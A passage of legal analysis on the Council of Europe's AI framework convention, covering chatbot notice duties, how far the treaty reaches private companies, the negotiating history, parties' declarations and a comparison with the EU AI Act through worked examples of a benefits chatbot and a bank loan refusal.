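Suppose the same office runs a chatbot called Sara, which answers questions about eligibility in fluent, friendly sentences. The explanatory report gives AI chatbots on government websites as an example of what "would likely trigger the notification obligation". Notice is unnecessary if the use of AI is obvious from the context, but a user could easily mistake Sara for an official. The office should therefore tell users that Sara is an AI chatbot, and a clear line at the start of the conversation would probably be enough.

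Unlike the other safeguards in Article 15, notice doesn't depend on a significant impact on human rights, so it can apply to a chatbot that makes no decisions if the chatbot falls within the treaty's general scope. Because states need only "seek to ensure" notice, one office's failure to give it wouldn't necessarily put the country in breach. A country with no rule or guidance on notice would be harder to defend.

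A user who learns that Sara is a machine may want to speak to a person. Until July 2023, the drafts would have required that option where appropriate. The final text doesn't, so the office could close its telephone line and still comply with Article 15(2).

This matters most when the chatbot is wrong. If Sara wrongly tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for a pension and the widow never applies, she has no refusal to appeal. She could complain to a competent authority, but she may not discover the mistake for years. If Sara instead processes her application and rejects it, an AI system has made the decision. The widow should then receive enough information to contest it, along with the procedural safeguards in Article 15(1). If her country also applied Convention 108+, she might have the right to be heard under its Article 9.

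## How the AI convention treats private companies

Article 3(1) of the AI convention requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. The convention therefore applies automatically to the benefits office and its chatbot, because a public authority runs them. For other companies, such as a private bank that uses a similar model to refuse a loan, a party must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how. It may apply Chapters II to VI, which include the remedies and safeguards in Articles 14 and 15, or take "other appropriate measures".

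### Public authorities and their contractors

The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines a public authority as any public-law body, from a municipality to a supranational organisation, or any private person exercising official powers. Paragraph 28 adds companies that work under contract with an authority or otherwise provide public services. The treaty therefore still covers a benefits office's fraud model if the office pays a software company to run it.

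Stoyanova expects disputes over what it means to act on a public authority's behalf, because lawyers disagree about which powers are public. A company that runs a prison plainly exercises public powers, but a private care home where the local council pays for some residents is a harder case.

### What a party must do about other companies

Under paragraph 29 of the explanatory report, the duty to address private-sector risks is binding and requires more than "merely acknowledging those risks". But voluntary measures can satisfy it, so a government could rely on an industry code for bank lending. Convention 108+ covers both companies and public bodies, and a code alone does not satisfy it.

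Voluntary measures must still conform with the AI convention's object and purpose, so a government would struggle to defend a code that only two of the country's thirty banks had joined.

Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration at any time. A government can opt out of applying Chapters II to VI to companies without giving a reason or meeting any condition. But it must still address the risks and report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done, and it can't use the choice to limit its other international human rights obligations.

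In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, GPPi's account of the negotiations, Hoxtell (2025) calls the result an opt-in because the chapters apply to companies only where a government decides they should. That label is reasonable for the chapters, but Hoxtell goes too far in saying that the treaty "excludes" private-sector applications, because every party must address the risks of those applications.

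### How the clause changed

The drafts of June 2022 and January 2023 covered both public and private actors, and their definitions of AI "providers" and "users" included companies. In comments compiled by the Council of Europe, its anti-racism commission nevertheless complained that some stricter rules in the first draft applied only to the public sector. Stoyanova compares the texts and shows that the July 2023 draft no longer regulated companies directly.

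The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published that December, left the question open and set out three options.

| Text | Public authorities and their contractors | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 and January 2023 | Covered | Covered |
| December 2023, Option A | Covered | Covered |
| December 2023, Option B | Covered | Parties take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention" |
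| December 2023, Option C | Covered | Covered in principle, but parties address risks "progressively" |
| Final text | Covered | Parties address risks by applying Chapters II to VI or by other appropriate measures |

Like Option B, the final clause limits automatic coverage to the public sector. Its duty to address "risks and impacts" comes from Option C. The clause drops the word "progressively", so a party can't treat the duty as a distant goal.

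*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), the report by the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur, describes other versions considered in early 2024. Some would have covered companies by default but let a state exclude them by declaration, and one of these set strict conditions for the exclusion. The drafting group, which included only states, settled on the present wording at the very end, and the full committee had no time for a meaningful debate on it.

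### Which governments wanted a narrower scope

States' negotiating positions are confidential, so the evidence about them comes mainly from leaks, interviews and press reports. In the leaked comments of September 2022, Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad", and Switzerland wanted the treaty to distinguish between public and private responsibilities. Neither country asked in those comments for companies to be left out.

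According to Hoxtell's interviews, the United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, including uses by government contractors. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, adds Israel as a fifth country and reports that all five threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* names the same five. Both wrongly describe the UK, a member state, as an observer, so the evidence about Israel is weaker than the evidence about the other four.

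The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted companies covered by default. It offered an opt-out with time limits, according to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*. But Hoxtell found that the Commission and many EU governments, including France's and Germany's, cared more about attracting members than about an ambitious text. They could compromise because the EU's AI Act would regulate companies in Europe anyway.

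### The three recorded declarations

In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed three declarations on private companies. Norway declared on signing in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025 without naming any. The EU declared on ratifying in May 2026 that it would apply those chapters to companies by implementing the AI Act, and that other EU law might contribute.

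The list predates Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification on 28 October, which should have come with its own declaration. Canada, Japan, the UK and the US had signed without declaring a choice, so Ukraine was the only country on the list with the weaker option. Ukraine does not appear in any of these accounts among the states that fought for that option.

The AI Act is much more detailed than the convention. It places duties directly on companies that supply or use AI systems, bans some practices, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, including recruitment and the assessment of people's creditworthiness.

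| AI Act article | What it requires | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (human oversight) | Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and override their output | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 (duties of users) | Organisations using high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them, and tell individuals when a system helps to decide about them | 2 December 2027 |
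| 50 (notice) | Suppliers must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 (explanation) | People can ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, but probably of no practical use until 2 December 2027 |

The 2027 dates are for stand-alone systems such as credit-scoring software. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the new schedule. Article 86 was not postponed, so the general date in the amended *Article 113* appears to apply to it. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules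 that define those systems don't apply until December 2027.

If three more signatories ratify the convention soon, it could enter into force before the AI Act's rules on human oversight apply. The EU would then have to rely on other legislation, mainly the GDPR, to keep its promise about companies.

Another gap would remain after 2027, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes life and health insurance but not home insurance. If an insurer's model led it to refuse people home insurance because of their ethnicity, the effect on human rights could be significant enough for the convention to cover it, but Articles 14, 26 and 86 of the AI Act would not apply. Any remedy would have to come from equality law and the GDPR.

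### The argument over scope

Critics point out that companies build and run many of the AI systems that affect people's rights. Civil society groups told the negotiators that leaving companies out would give them "a blank check". Defenders reply that governments have different responsibilities, and American officials saw the treaty mainly as a way for democracies to agree on how states should use AI. Those different responsibilities are a good reason to place extra duties on governments, but they don't explain why someone who loses a job opportunity to a discriminatory model should have less protection when the employer is a company.

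Ævarsdóttir and the Assembly also argue that human rights law already obliges states to protect people from abuses by companies, so a treaty with separate, looser rules for the private sector is inconsistent with that law. The defence of the convention is stronger on this point, because Article 3(1)(b) preserves those obligations and adds a binding duty to address AI risks. Stoyanova compares this approach with the European Convention on Human Rights, which also reaches companies indirectly, through the duties it places on states.

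Critics also object that people can't depend on measures that may be voluntary. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which took part as an observer, warned of "an important protection gap". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, expected the treaty's general wording to lead countries to apply it differently. The Supervisor also said that limiting the treaty to the public sector would contradict its purpose.

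Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because even a party that applies the chapters has wide discretion over how to do so. That is true of much of the treaty, but the difference is clearer for Article 14. A government that applies the chapters must make sure that people can get enough information to contest a company's decision and have somewhere to complain, while one that chooses other measures has no such specific duty. The critics are therefore right that the choice can matter to the person affected.

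Critics and defenders disagree about whether the compromise was necessary. Campaigners told the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, that the United States could seek an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted an opt-out with conditions, which would have kept companies covered by default. Defenders answer that stricter treaties attract fewer ratifications and that a treaty without the United States would have had less influence. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* makes the first of these points.

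The compromise may have secured the American signature, but so far none of the United States, Canada, Japan, the UK or Israel has ratified the convention. Its drawback is already visible in Ukraine's declaration. If several of those five countries ratify, the compromise will be easier to defend, because even the weaker option would then bind governments that might otherwise have stayed out.

Defenders also point out that declarations can improve. The drafters expected parties that chose other measures to develop their approaches over time. The Assembly hopes that the parties' reports and peer pressure will lead governments to do more. It approved the draft unanimously in April 2024, as Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reports, but regretted the unequal treatment of the public and private sectors and urged all member states to apply the chapters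 in full to companies. A year later, Ukraine, a member state, chose not to do so.

The amendment rule does not require changes to be improvements. A government that has applied the chapters to companies could later switch to other measures if it still met its remaining human rights obligations. Peer pressure might discourage this, but the Conference of the Parties couldn't prevent it.

### National security, defence and research

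Article 3 also contains three exclusions, which apply whichever declaration a party makes. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, even when a company carries them out, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. It does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development until a system becomes available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A bank could therefore test a new scoring model on old, anonymised applications without the treaty applying, but probably not on live customers. The negotiators' usual roles were reversed on national security. Hoxtell reports that the United States wanted it covered, while the European Commission had no mandate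 from EU governments to agree. Ævarsdóttir called a blanket exemption "completely unjustified", because the European Convention on Human Rights and Convention 108+ both apply to national security and allow restrictions only under conditions. Parties must report on their treatment of companies, but not on their use of the national security exemption.

### A loan refusal by a private bank

Suppose a woman applies to a private bank for a €15,000 loan and the bank's machine-learning model gives her a low score. A loan officer spends ten minutes on her file and refuses the loan, mainly because of the score. The applicant suspects that the model gives lower scores to people from her neighbourhood, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Assume that the convention is in force, that her country is a party and that she has enough evidence of discrimination to meet the convention's human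 rights threshold.

If her country has made the same declaration as Norway, it must apply Articles 14 and 15 to the bank. National law should let her get enough information to contest the refusal and let her complain to a competent body such as an equality regulator. The government must also have measures to counter discrimination by AI systems and manage their risks, since those duties are in the same chapters. But the bank wouldn't necessarily have to ask a second person to look at her application.

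Under a declaration like Ukraine's, the government must address the risk of discriminatory lending, but Articles 14 and 15 don't determine what a borrower receives when a bank refuses her a loan. The government might rely on a voluntary code under which banks explain refusals. If her bank follows the code, she could learn as much as she would under the Norwegian declaration. If the bank never joined, she would have to use whatever discrimination or data protection law her country already has. Her government might be in breach of the convention if its measures left many borrowers in this position, but the Conference of the Parties couldn't order the bank to reconsider.

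In an EU country, the AI Act treats the bank's model as high-risk, but the duties on human oversight don't apply until December 2027. Even then, they will cover a model that was already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If the duties apply, the bank must tell her that it used the system and have a competent person oversee it. Article 86 would entitle her to an explanation, but she would need the GDPR to seek a new decision. The refusal might fall outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions because the officer spent ten minutes on it. Under the SCHUFA judgment, however, she could argue that the score was itself the decision, because the bank relied on it so heavily.

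If the bank were running a student loan scheme for the government, it would be acting on behalf of a public authority, and even a country that had made the same declaration as Ukraine would have to apply Articles 14 and 15 to the refusal.
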